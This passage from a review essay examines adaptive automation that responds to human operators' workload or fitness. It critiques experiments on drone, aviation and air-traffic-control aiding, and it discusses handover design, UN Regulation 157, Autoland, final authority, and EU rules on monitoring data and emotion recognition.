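Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers measured it. The index uses performance and compliance as inputs, so a reminder that gets someone to answer a message can lower the index even if they feel just as busy. Rauffet also attributes part of the better compliance to the machine taking over tasks that had become secondary for the operator. That part was achieved by the person and machine together, so it is weaker evidence that the operator was coping better.

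The comparison with an earlier group is another weakness. The researchers did not randomly assign people to receive help, so the groups could have differed in skill, training or how the sessions ran. To show that the workload trigger mattered, the study would also have needed a group that received the same help at other times.

The statistics are also unclear. Rauffet describes the test on time at level 4 as paired, which requires two measurements from each person or from matched people. The reported 45 degrees of freedom would require 46 pairs. The two groups contained 46 people in total, so a standard test for separate groups would have 44 degrees of freedom.

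If the researchers used a test for separate groups and described it wrongly, the reduction in time at level 4 would still be significant by itself. But they report at least six comparisons and no correction for multiple comparisons. With a simple correction for six, only the improvement in detecting vehicles would remain significant. The experiment's evidence that participants found more vehicles is therefore much stronger than its evidence that the system relieved them.

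### Transparent displays and forced handovers

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) examined how the machine should behave once something has triggered a handover. Twenty-four US Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, used a simple simulator in which they had to respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel, all at the same time.

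The researchers used a task-load model as the trigger so that they did not have to interpret bodily signals. The model assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of task conditions. The system tracked this score over the previous ten seconds and, because it knew the scenario, predicted it five seconds ahead. When the score rose above a red line, the system selected the task whose automation should reduce workload most. When the score fell below a green line, the system selected a task to return to the operator. The automation scored about 80% on most tasks, similar to or slightly better than a novice.

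Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, which combined two displays with two kinds of handover:

- The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the workload estimate and the thresholds. Aviators could also use it to adjust some of the system's rules. The opaque display had only the automation switches.
- In voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. In forced handovers, the system moved the task itself and the aviator could not change the allocation.

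The simulation froze at intervals, and aviators answered questions that tested the three parts of situation awareness. The table shows average results, without the minus signs that Vogl and colleagues added to the radio, warning-light and multitasking scores so that higher numbers would mean higher workload.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
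| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio score (%) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Warning-light score (%) | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

The clearest result is that aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the handovers. Averaged across the two displays, comprehension was 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones. Part of this advantage may come from memory, because one question was which tasks the system had automated in the previous round, and someone who had operated the switches would find that easier to answer. Still, an operator needs to know which tasks the machine is doing.

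Voluntary handovers had a drawback too. Perception scores were significantly lower, perhaps because aviators had to spend time considering each suggestion. Radio scores were much higher, but some of those points may have come from the automation performing the radio task.

When the handover had been voluntary, aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while the machine managed it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but their trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. Automation that scores about 80% still needs checking, so looking at the task less could also be a sign of complacency.

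The findings on transparency are much harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and worsened multitasking, monitoring of the warning lights and projection. But in their table, average multitasking efficiency, warning-light scores and projection were all higher with the transparent display. The warning-light scores were only slightly higher, and projection more than doubled, from 0.29 to 0.63. Either the table or the interpretation must contain an error. Aviators' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays.

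Comprehension is the exception, because both the table and the text show it was lower with the transparent display. The extra panel may have distracted aviators from their tasks. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays and voluntary handovers as the default, with explanations available on request and forced handovers only in emergencies. Their data give clearer support for letting operators control the handover than for hiding the machine's reasoning.

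Even the result on handovers comes from comparing control of the automation with no control, so it doesn't show how aviators would respond if the system moved a task automatically but let them take it back. Vogl and colleagues also acknowledge the argument that a forced handover can be a vital safety net if a pilot is incapacitated or slow to respond, but the experiment did not test that situation.

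### When to start, hold and withdraw help

Help that works can remove the condition that triggered it, as in the earlier example of the naval officer whose tracks were repeatedly reassigned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator's workload is 75 and the system takes over a task whenever workload reaches 70. Taking over the task lowers workload to 50. If the same threshold also ends the help, the system immediately returns the task, workload rises back to 75, and the system takes the task again. This oscillation gives the operator a new handover each time.

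Separate thresholds for starting and ending help, like CODA's, can prevent it, but only if they are far enough apart. An ending threshold of 60 would make no difference here, because the operator's workload with help is 50. For a steady level of demand, the rule is:

starting threshold − ending threshold > reduction in workload from the help

With an ending threshold of 40, the gap between the thresholds is 30, which is larger than the reduction of 25. Help continues until the operator's workload falls below 40. When the task returns, workload rises by 25 to just under 65, still below the starting threshold of 70.

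A wide gap can also delay the task's return to the operator too long, because the same help does not always reduce workload by the same amount. If taking over the task reduced workload by only 10, the system would keep the task until the workload without help fell below 50. The operator might have been ready to resume it much earlier, and would have had longer to lose track of it.

A task-load model addresses the problem more directly. The Army system had a score for every combination of task conditions, so a similar system could calculate what the operator's workload would be after a task was returned to them, and wait until that workload was low enough. Physiological signals alone cannot provide this estimate, because they reflect only the work the operator is doing now. A system that relies on them would also need a model of how much each task adds to workload.

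A waiting period before help starts, which CODA also has, keeps brief surges from triggering it. Requiring help to last at least two minutes would prevent several handovers in quick succession. But with a single threshold, this minimum would only slow the oscillation, because the system would still return the task at the end of each period and then take it away again.

The right durations depend on the countermeasure. A flashing message can stop as soon as the operator reads it, and restarting it does little harm. Moving a task between the operator and the automation every few seconds is much more disruptive. Any waiting period also needs an exception for urgent events.

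Neither of the two main experiments settles these questions. Rauffet describes what started each aid but not how long it lasted or what ended it. The Army system had separate thresholds for overload and underload, but the researchers did not compare different gaps between them or different minimum durations. Their published averages also do not show how many handovers each aviator experienced, so frequent changes, as well as the lack of control, may have contributed to the poor comprehension under forced handovers.

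### Handing a task back

A low workload reading may show that an operator has time to take back a task, but not that they know what has happened to it. Before returning the task, the system therefore needs some evidence that the operator is following it again.

Eye movements could provide part of that evidence. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* cites studies in which people's gaze was strongly related to standard measures of situation awareness and could predict the timing of handovers. Vogl and colleagues suggest using such measures to delay or adjust a handover when awareness begins to decline. But an operator can look at a display without understanding it, so a system might also ask them to confirm one important fact, such as which drone is low on fuel.

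The three transparency levels are a useful guide to what the operator needs to know before taking over. When a drone task returns to the operator, the display could show the drone's position and current goal, why the machine changed its route, and when the drone is expected to need attention next. If time is short, the position, goal and next event matter most. A full record of what the machine did in the operator's absence would give them more to read just when they need to act.

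A system could also return the task in stages. It might first highlight the relevant drones while still controlling them, then recommend actions for the operator to approve, and finally hand over direct control. At each stage, the operator could notice a misunderstanding before it affected the aircraft. If the operator did not respond, the machine would keep the task or put it in a safe condition, for example by making the drone circle in place. Returning the task in stages works only while the automation can still perform it. If the machine is returning the task because it has failed, there may be no time for stages, and the operator will need a warning before the failure.

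## Whether state-triggered help improves performance more than other help

Kostenko and Rauffet's drone study compared state-triggered help only with no help, which is a weak test of the trigger. The sensors and classifier are justified only if state-triggered help works better than the same help delivered in a simpler way.

### What each control condition can rule out

A trial can keep the help the same and change only what starts it. There are four useful comparisons:

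- Random help. The system gives the same amount of help at random times. If operators do just as well, the timing of the state trigger adds nothing.
- Help timed to another person's state, called a yoked control. Each participant receives help on the schedule that someone else's signals produced. This also matches how often help starts and how long it lasts.
- Constant help. The help stays on throughout, which tests whether there is any benefit in switching it off.
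- A cheaper trigger. The system responds to performance, events or task load, or the operator presses a button.

When everyone in a yoked study works through the same scenario, they are all busy at about the same moments, so help triggered by another person's signals may arrive at roughly the right time. If participants still perform better when their own signals trigger the help, the individual's state probably matters; otherwise, the timetable of the task might have been a good enough trigger.

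An invented example shows how much the choice of control condition matters. A 20-minute session has five busy minutes, with two errors a minute, and 15 quiet minutes, with 0.2 errors a minute. Help halves the error rate while it is on. The state trigger turns help on for five minutes, four of which are busy.

| Condition | Minutes of help | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 13.0 |
| Random help | 5 | 11.4 |
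| State-triggered help | 5 | 8.9 |
| Help in every busy minute | 5 | 8.0 |
| Constant help | 20 | 6.5 |

In this example, state-triggered help reduces errors by 32% compared with no help and by 22% compared with random help. A simple rule based on how busy the task is would reduce errors further, and constant help would reduce them most. But the example leaves out the drawbacks of constant help. If operators who always had help lost track of the task and made three more errors when the automation failed, their total would rise to 9.5, which is more than with state-triggered help.

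*Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a proposal for stabilising people's mental states during demanding tasks, cites a 2024 randomised crossover trial of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease as the clearest proof that the closed loop itself is beneficial, and not just the stimulation. Some trials of this kind are blinded, which is harder with operators because they usually notice when a display changes or a drone slows down.

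### Random help as the control

Wilson and Russell used random help as a control in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007). Ten trained volunteers each supervised four simulated drones while a neural network used their physiological signals to detect high workload.

The researchers set the threshold for high workload in two ways. The individual threshold was the difficulty level that was high for that operator, and the group threshold was an average across operators. They also tried two rules for ending the aid.

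Performance was significantly better with state-triggered aid than with random aid or no aid. Individual thresholds also worked better than group ones. The comparison with random aid is some of the best evidence for state-triggered help, because it controls for the possibility that any extra help would have done as much good. It is fair only if both conditions gave similar amounts of aid, and a rule that ends aid later gives the operator more of it.

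In a similar simulation in Russell's 2005 dissertation, aid increased mission effectiveness by 67%. But much of this total benefit could have come from the extra time operators had when their drones slowed down, regardless of what triggered the aid.

The advantage of individual thresholds also has more than one explanation. A system could account for differences between operators without using physiological sensors during the mission, by recording the level of difficulty at which each person's performance starts to fall and using that level as a task-load trigger.

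Wilson and Russell's random control cannot rule out that a trigger based on image difficulty would have worked as well. The simulator already had data on which radar images were difficult, so it could have slowed the drones whenever one appeared. In a real mission, software might be unable to identify a difficult image until the operator struggles with it, and physiological signals could then be more useful.

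A 2003 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues tested NASA's engagement loop in a similar way. Participants performed better when their own brain signals controlled the changes than under yoked or random control.

### Brain-triggered help for air traffic controllers

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested a brain-signal trigger in a realistic air traffic control simulator in Toulouse. The 12 participants were finishing three years of controller training. Each handled two comparable 15-minute scenarios in random order, one with adaptive help and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five, and the researchers excluded the transition between them from the analysis.

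The workload index combined theta activity at the front of the head with alpha activity further back, averaged over 30 seconds. Each student first did three minutes of easy work and three of hard work, which set a personal threshold. The classifier averaged 75% accuracy on this calibration data.

When the index rose above the threshold, the radar screen showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, and marked possible collisions with a shrinking box instead of a blinking colour. The students kept all their tasks, so the trial tested changes to the display rather than handovers of control.

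| Outcome | With adaptive help | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction-time index | Faster | 0.045 |
| Workload questionnaire | Lower, but not significantly | 0.068 |
| Brain index, heavy traffic | Lower | 0.04 |
| Brain index, light traffic | No significant difference | 0.95 |

Help also came on more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic (*p* = 0.04), as the researchers intended. But the paper reports seven main comparisons, and none would remain significant after a simple correction for multiple comparisons. The lower brain index is also hard to interpret, because the same index triggered the help and because hiding aircraft may change brain activity just by leaving less to look at.

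More seriously, the trial compared adaptive help only with no help. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could lower workload too far, but they did not test this. The students might have worked just as quickly with the altered display on all the time, or with one that changed when traffic reached a set level.

The same paper describes a 2014 trial in which four experienced controllers used a system that combined brain signals with traffic indicators. The controllers felt they performed better with adaptive help, but the difference was not significant.

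### Heart rate against performance

In *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types*, Lagu, Landry and Yoo (2013) directly compared heart rate with a simpler trigger, performance, for changing the division of tasks. Their two experiments also varied the type of change. The system could reallocate a whole task, reallocate part of it, or change the form of part of it to make it easier ("partial transformation").

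Adaptive allocation improved performance on the main task by an average of 6% but did not improve it on the secondary task. This average combines reallocations triggered by heart rate with those triggered by performance, so it does not measure the benefit of monitoring heart rate. Heart rate also triggered many more reallocations than performance did.

Lagu's dissertation on this research, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, reports that heart rate combined with partial transformation led to nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. In that experiment, triggering help by heart rate therefore led to many more errors than triggering it by performance when the help was partial transformation, and showed no clear advantage with the other kind of help.

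This result does not rule out better physiological triggers. Heart rate alone is a crude signal, and Wilson and Russell's network also used brain and eye measurements. A wider gap between the starting and ending thresholds might also have prevented some of the reallocations. But a performance trigger takes so little to set up that a physiological one needs to work clearly better to be worth using.

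### Individual workload models

A physiological trigger might work better if it used different signals for each person. In *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with 62 psychology students. The students watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved. In the harder condition, they also looked for threats in a video from a ground robot.

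The system first used sensors to measure each student's brain, heart, eyes and blood flow during five minutes of the map task alone and five minutes of both tasks. Any measure that changed by at least half a standard deviation between the two recordings became one of that student's workload "markers".

During the test, the workload index was the share of a student's markers that showed the same kind of change again, so three markers out of four gave an index of 0.75. Each sample covered two minutes, and a new one started every 30 seconds. Once the index reached 0.62 in three samples in a row, the help turned on and stayed on, with a beep whenever an icon changed. Students whose signals had not triggered the help after ten minutes got it for the last five minutes anyway.

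The table shows the share of map changes that students identified correctly while doing both tasks.

| What started the beep | Students | Without beep | With beep | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own signals | 15 | 38.8% | 55.9% | 17.1 |
| The system, near the end | 47 | 43.7% | 52.2% | 8.5 |

Teo and colleagues conclude that help is more effective when it responds to the individual's workload. But the students' signals, rather than random assignment, determined which group they were in, so the groups contained different kinds of people as well as having different triggers for help.

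The students who triggered the beep started 4.9 points below the other group, which accounts for more than half of their extra gain. They had more room to improve, and some might have scored higher the second time without any help. With the beep on, they scored 3.8 points more than the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The timing of the measurements may also have helped them. The harder scenario began with five minutes of the map task alone, but a student's signals could trigger the beep after three minutes. The researchers measured performance over the first five minutes with the beep, so the score of anyone who triggered it early would include some time on the map task alone, which was easier.

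The paper's figures also conflict. A separate table puts the score with the beep at 67.8%, not 52.2%, for 43 of the 47 students in the second group. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because it is identical to those students' score with the beep on the map task alone. If it were correct, the beep would have helped the second group more than the first.

The trigger did not clearly distinguish easy from hard work. It turned on the beep for 15 of the 62 students in the harder scenario and for 10 in the easier one, where they should not have needed it. Six students triggered it in both scenarios, nine only in the harder one, and four only in the easier one. The difference between nine and four could easily be chance.

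Unneeded help also did some harm. In the easier scenario, the average number of false alarms rose from 0.9 to 1.6 among students who triggered the beep, but fell from 0.9 to 0.5 among the others. In the harder scenario, the two groups together spotted fewer threats in the video once the beep was on, perhaps because it drew their attention to the map.

A fairer trial could use the same sensors and beep. Whenever a student's index crossed the threshold, the system would start the beep either immediately or several minutes later, chosen at random. Both groups would then consist of students whose signals indicated high workload.

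### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a robotics trial that comes closer to isolating the effect of the trigger. Thirty people operated two pairs of robot arms, and the trial compared manual control, help triggered by the geometry of the task, and help triggered by the operator's estimated emotional state. Both triggers started the same help, in which the system moved one pair of arms towards an object while the operator continued to control the other pair.

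The emotional trigger used heart signals, arm movements and video of the face. It started help when the estimated probability that the operator was frustrated, stressed, tired or sad stayed above a threshold for one second. A cooldown period then prevented help from starting again too soon.

The state trigger did not improve task performance, which was comparable across the conditions. The main benefit Liang and colleagues report is an increase of up to 39.7% in "productive" (focused or happy) states. That increase is relative to manual control, so it does not show how much better the emotional trigger was than the geometric one. Less frustration could still be valuable on a long shift, even if it did not affect performance in a short trial.

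*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight licensed pilots on preflight checks in virtual reality, with baseline guidance, random guidance or guidance adapted to blood-oxygen signals from the brain. A language model chose the combination of text, sound and visual cues, and how much detail to give. Pilots tended to finish faster with the adaptive guidance, but the difference was not significant. With only eight pilots, the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

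Another simple alternative is to let people adjust the difficulty themselves. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) compared this with a model that adjusted a virtual-reality training game using eye movements and other physiological signals. Although participants did not have to choose the difficulty when the model adjusted it, their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods (*p* = 0.177), including when they had a second task to do.

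*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) compared adaptive difficulty with a fixed order of five levels, from easiest to hardest. In the fixed order, the workload classifier had no control over the task. It labelled workload as high for seven of 14 trainees at the easiest level but only five at the hardest, and its label never changed for half of the trainees.

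Practice may have made the later levels feel easier, so workload may not have risen with difficulty. But if a classifier gives someone the same label at all five levels, the training cannot adapt to changes in their workload. A disappointing result with such a classifier would be weak evidence about whether a more sensitive trigger could help.

### What small and short trials can detect

The better-controlled experiments support timing help to the operator's needs, since state-triggered help did better than random help in Wilson and Russell's trial and in NASA's. The evidence for timing it with physiological signals is much weaker. Heart rate was not clearly a better trigger than performance, and task performance was no better with the emotional trigger than with the geometric one.

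Small samples make it hard to detect differences between state-triggered help and other help. A trial in which 12 people each try two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average improvement is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of individual improvements. With 30 people, an average improvement of about 0.5 standard deviations is enough for the same chance of detection.

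Comparing two kinds of help usually requires more participants than comparing help with no help, because the difference is usually smaller. In the invented example, state-triggered help prevented 4.1 errors compared with no help but about 2.5 compared with random help. If individual results varied equally in each comparison, the comparison with random help would need nearly three times as many participants as the comparison with no help. The state trigger and the task rule differed by 0.9 errors, so comparing them would need about 20 times as many participants as the comparison with no help.

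The simulated tasks also favour task-based triggers, which are easy to build because researchers usually decide in advance when the work will become hard. Real work is less predictable, so physiological signals might add more there if they remain reliable. Students may benefit from help that an experienced controller would find distracting.

Some harms and benefits may not appear in short sessions. The scenarios in Aricò and colleagues' and Teo and colleagues' studies lasted 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether operators lose skills or start to rely on the help too much. The level of automation in Lagu and colleagues' experiments was still changing after 30 minutes, so even these longer sessions did not show how the system would settle. In Teo and colleagues' trial, a beep also accompanied every map change, so students never had to cope with a change that had no beep.

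Operators may also learn to work with a state-triggered system. In *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance*, the person and the system adapt to each other. People might learn when to expect help and plan around it, or they might stop making an effort and rely on the system instead. A trial would need repeated sessions over days or weeks to tell which happens. It would also need to include yoked or constant help in the same sessions to show whether the trigger was responsible.

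## Who may take control and who may see the data

Some cars and aircraft can already act without a person's agreement, but they check only whether the person is present and responding, which is a coarser test than estimating operator functional state. This test has only two outcomes, whereas a graded estimate of capacity requires someone to decide how low is too low. A person who is wrongly judged unresponsive can usually correct the error by pressing a button or taking hold of the steering wheel.

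The two can work together. In the earlier example of rare overload, the classifier produced 98 false triggers in about 17 hours. Suppose each trigger only prompted the operator to press a button, and control moved if they did not. If a capable operator answered 99 prompts out of 100, the 98 false triggers would cause about one unnecessary takeover. But the operator would get a prompt about every nine minutes, and would get no help in most of the 18 real overloads, because an overloaded person can usually still press a button.

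### Drivers who stop responding

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies a test of this kind to cars with automated lane-keeping systems. The regulation covers speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The system drives while it is on, but the driver must remain available to take over.

If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a "transition demand", an instruction to take over. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls, and must have detected at least two of them within the last 30 seconds. The table shows what happens if the driver falls asleep and the manufacturer has used the longest periods the regulation allows before the transition demand.

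| Time | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Detects signs of availability for the last time |
| 30 s | Classes the driver as unavailable and gives a warning |
| 45 s | Issues a transition demand, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration |
| 49 s | Makes the demand more insistent, including vibration |
| 55 s | May start a minimum-risk manoeuvre |

The minimum-risk manoeuvre stops the car with its hazard lights on. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 160 metres. Systems that work above 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes to reach a safer stopping place.

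At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in the 55 seconds before it began to stop. It would still be driving itself, so this is much less dangerous than falling asleep at the wheel of an ordinary car. The regulation sets a minimum of ten seconds between the transition demand and the manoeuvre, to give the driver a chance to respond, but no maximum. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

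These checks show that a driver is awake but reveal little about how well the driver could handle difficult traffic. When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the car must confirm that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. A very tired or drunk driver could pass that check. If the car has just stopped because the driver failed to respond, the driver could also drive it away manually, since the regulation requires only the automated system to be disabled until the next engine start.

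The rules use estimates of drowsiness and distraction mainly as a basis for warnings. The EU's requirements for distraction warnings have applied to new vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, reports that the suppliers' association CLEPA sees no need to test drowsiness warnings for specificity or positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are correct). An occasional false warning may be tolerable, but a regulator would need both figures before letting the same detector take control.

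The time limits in Regulation 157 appear unchanged. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation and amendments up to January 2026. The summaries of changes up to 2025 that accompany GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) include no changes to the driver checks or their timing.

A broader regulation for automated driving is pending. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported its approval in June, with entry into force expected in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July giving governments six months to object, so the regulation was not yet in force in early December. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change that would stop Regulation 157 from applying to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

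### Aircraft that land themselves

An aircraft cannot pull over, so it needs a way to land if the pilot stops responding. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020 for a small turboprop, lets a passenger start an automatic landing with a button. The system can also start by itself in some emergencies, such as a loss of cabin pressure that could leave the pilot unconscious. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway. A pilot who recovers can disconnect it.

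The first landing of this kind in a real emergency took place in Colorado in December 2025, and the pilots remained conscious. Their King Air lost cabin pressure, Autoland started automatically, and the aircraft broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on because of the cloud, ice and mountains around them.

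Cabin pressure is an event trigger, and here it activated even though the pilots could still fly. It was still a sensible trigger, because waiting for proof that they were unconscious could have used up the time needed to descend. The pilots could also overrule it, so the decision remained theirs. But air traffic controllers had been wrongly told who was in charge, which could have caused trouble if the pilots had taken over and been unable to tell them.

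### When the machine should have the last word

The case for letting a machine take control on its own authority is strongest when the operator cannot respond at all. An unconscious pilot cannot approve or veto a handover, so a system that always waited for approval could not help that pilot.

Letting the machine take control also makes sense when harm is only seconds away. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and does not estimate the pilot's state. It waits until almost the last moment, by which time a capable pilot would normally have acted.

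When there is more time, the person should usually decide. They may know something the system does not, and they can notice if it has misread them. The US Army aviators described earlier also understood the situation better when they controlled the handovers themselves. A simple calculation shows how long a system can afford to wait for an answer:

time to ask = time until harm − time the machine needs to prevent it

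Suppose a drone will enter restricted airspace in 60 seconds and the automation needs 15 seconds to turn it away. That leaves 45 seconds to consult the operator. If the automation detects the problem only 20 seconds before the boundary, that leaves five seconds, which the controllers who reviewed CODA considered much too short even for a veto. The automation might then turn the drone and let the operator reverse the decision afterwards.

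The calculation assumes that the machine can predict both times accurately and prevent the harm. If its forecast is poor, an urgent warning could be used as an excuse to bypass the operator.

In the NASA patent application *Method and System for Collaborative Task-Based Allocation Between Human and Autonomous Systems*, Samani, Jessop and colleagues (2022) ask whether final authority should change with the circumstances. They note that most studies give it to the human, but warn that always favouring the human could increase errors when the person has lost track of the situation or distrusts the automation. One of the inventors, Alan Pope, helped develop NASA's engagement index.

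### What an impaired person should be able to override

Many people who are unfit to continue can still move the controls. Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, can leave pilots feeling confident while their judgment gets worse. Their insistence that they are fine is then poor evidence of fitness, but a healthy pilot might say the same thing when a faulty sensor wrongly indicates impairment.

NASA's design distinguishes impairment from incapacitation and allows responses to vary with the type and degree of impairment. It displays the operator's estimated state and can let the operator stop a change in the division of tasks before it happens. This protects an operator whom the system has misjudged, but an operator whose judgment is impaired can also stop the change. The application describes a mechanism for settling disputes between the operator and the system but gives no evidence that it settles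 them well.

Regulation 157 has more detailed rules for cars. The driver can override the system, but steering takes effect only above a threshold of force and duration, which must vary with factors that include whether the driver is attentive. Presumably, an inattentive driver has to steer more firmly, so that someone who slumps against the wheel does not take control by accident.

The regulation also requires that the driver override the system by braking harder than it does. It allows, but does not require, the accelerator to override the system, and only if the car still meets the safety requirements. The car may reduce or suppress any driver input that it detects would cause an imminent collision.

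This suggests that in other systems, too, an impaired person should keep the power to make the situation safer, such as by stopping a vehicle or calling for help, but should have to give more evidence of being fit before resuming a dangerous task. For example, a drone operator could always order the aircraft to circle but might have to pass a short check before flying it manually.

The principle is harder to apply to an aircraft close to the ground, where no single action is always safe. Another person, such as a second pilot or someone on the ground, could decide in these cases. That person would need to know what the system had detected and how certain the detection was, and would need a reliable connection to the aircraft.

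### Who is responsible after a judgment of unfitness

Responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the harm, but a change of control can make it unclear who that was. UN Regulation No. 171 avoids this problem for driver-assistance systems. These systems help with steering and speed but never replace the driver, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car throughout.

Regulation 157 prohibits the automated system from switching itself off and leaving an unresponsive driver in control. The regulation is a technical standard, however, and leaves the rules on drivers' behaviour to other laws.

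Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives itself, but the protection ends when the time for answering a transition demand runs out. A fair decision would then need to distinguish a driver who ignored the demand from one who had a stroke. The government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in 2027.

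When a system records that an operator is unfit, the organisation also takes on responsibilities. Suppose the system estimates that a controller is too tired to continue, but a supervisor leaves them in place because there is no replacement. If an accident follows, the record could show that the employer had a warning. The controller should not bear all the blame for continuing a shift they had no practical way to leave.

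Employers and manufacturers might respond by avoiding such records, or by setting the threshold so low that the system takes control from operators whenever there is any doubt. An agreed procedure would reduce both temptations. It could specify who receives the warning, what they must do and how the operator can challenge the estimate. It could also state that the estimate is not proof that the operator was unfit.

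### Who may see the record

Regulation 157 requires the car to record each transition demand and its cause, including whether the driver was unavailable or out of the seat. The car must also record when it reduced or suppressed the driver's input. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second. These entries would help an investigator work out who was in control before a crash, and the car can record them without keeping a video of the driver's face.

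An entry of "driver unavailability" may mean that the driver was asleep, ill or looking away, or that the car could no longer monitor enough signs that the driver was available. Someone reading the record months later could easily mistake it for proof of negligence. The regulation leaves access to national and regional law, so whether police, insurers or employers may see the record depends on the jurisdiction.

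EU law is stricter about drowsiness and distraction warnings. Under Article 6 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), these systems may not continuously record data or keep more than they need for their purpose. They must delete the data immediately after processing and never make them available to third parties. The systems can therefore warn a driver without creating a record that an employer could read.

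If a system deletes its data immediately, researchers cannot check how often it was wrong. The forecast of a rare landing deviation described earlier might need data from 50,000 approaches. One compromise would be to collect detailed data only from volunteers during testing, under the control of researchers who have no say in the volunteers' careers, and to keep much less data in routine use.

Aviation has a precedent for separating safety data from discipline. EU rules require airlines that monitor flight data from their large aircraft to keep the programme non-punitive and protect the sources of the data. The same principle could apply to operator state, but bodily signals are more personal than an aircraft's speed and height. A heart sensor meant to measure workload might reveal an irregular heartbeat, and the pilot could lose their medical certificate as a result.

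People who expect monitoring to harm their careers may refuse it or learn to defeat it. In 2023, the American Transportation Research Institute reported that surveyed truck drivers who worked with driver-facing cameras rated their approval of them at about 2.2 out of 10 on average. Cameras differ from brain or heart sensors, but these drivers' reactions suggest that familiarity does not guarantee acceptance.

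A ban on using the monitoring record for discipline would remove one reason for operators to resist being monitored. The ban would probably need a narrow exception for deliberate misconduct, such as disabling the monitor. A dip in estimated capacity should lead to rest, help or a change of duties, because punishing people for being tired encourages them to hide it. Operators should also be able to see their own records and correct obvious errors.

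### The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, which can include heart signals, brain signals and facial expressions.

The ban does not cover fatigue detection. The Act's preamble distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A fatigue monitor therefore does not need the safety exception, though data protection and employment law still apply to it.

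Workload is less clear because the Act does not mention it in this context. An estimate of whether a controller can handle more aircraft would not normally count as an inference about emotion, but using the same signals to label the controller "anxious" or "frustrated" would. A system that detected distress would also be inferring emotion, even if its output were called "workload".

The trigger in the robot-arm trial described earlier estimated operators' emotions, so a workplace version would probably count as emotion recognition. The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, as protecting life and health, and does not accept general monitoring of stress at work. An employer might therefore be able to justify the trigger if it prevented the arms from injuring someone, but not if it only kept workers in a more "productive" state.

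A system that falls outside the ban may still count as high-risk. That category includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal characteristics, which could include a system that reassigns work because an operator is tired. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, but data protection law already applied to workplace monitoring.

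The Act leaves most detailed requirements for AI in aircraft to aviation law. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was moving towards requirements for specific uses of AI. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not protect the naval officers or military drone operators for whom researchers designed many of the systems described earlier.

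### Monitoring as a reason to cut crews

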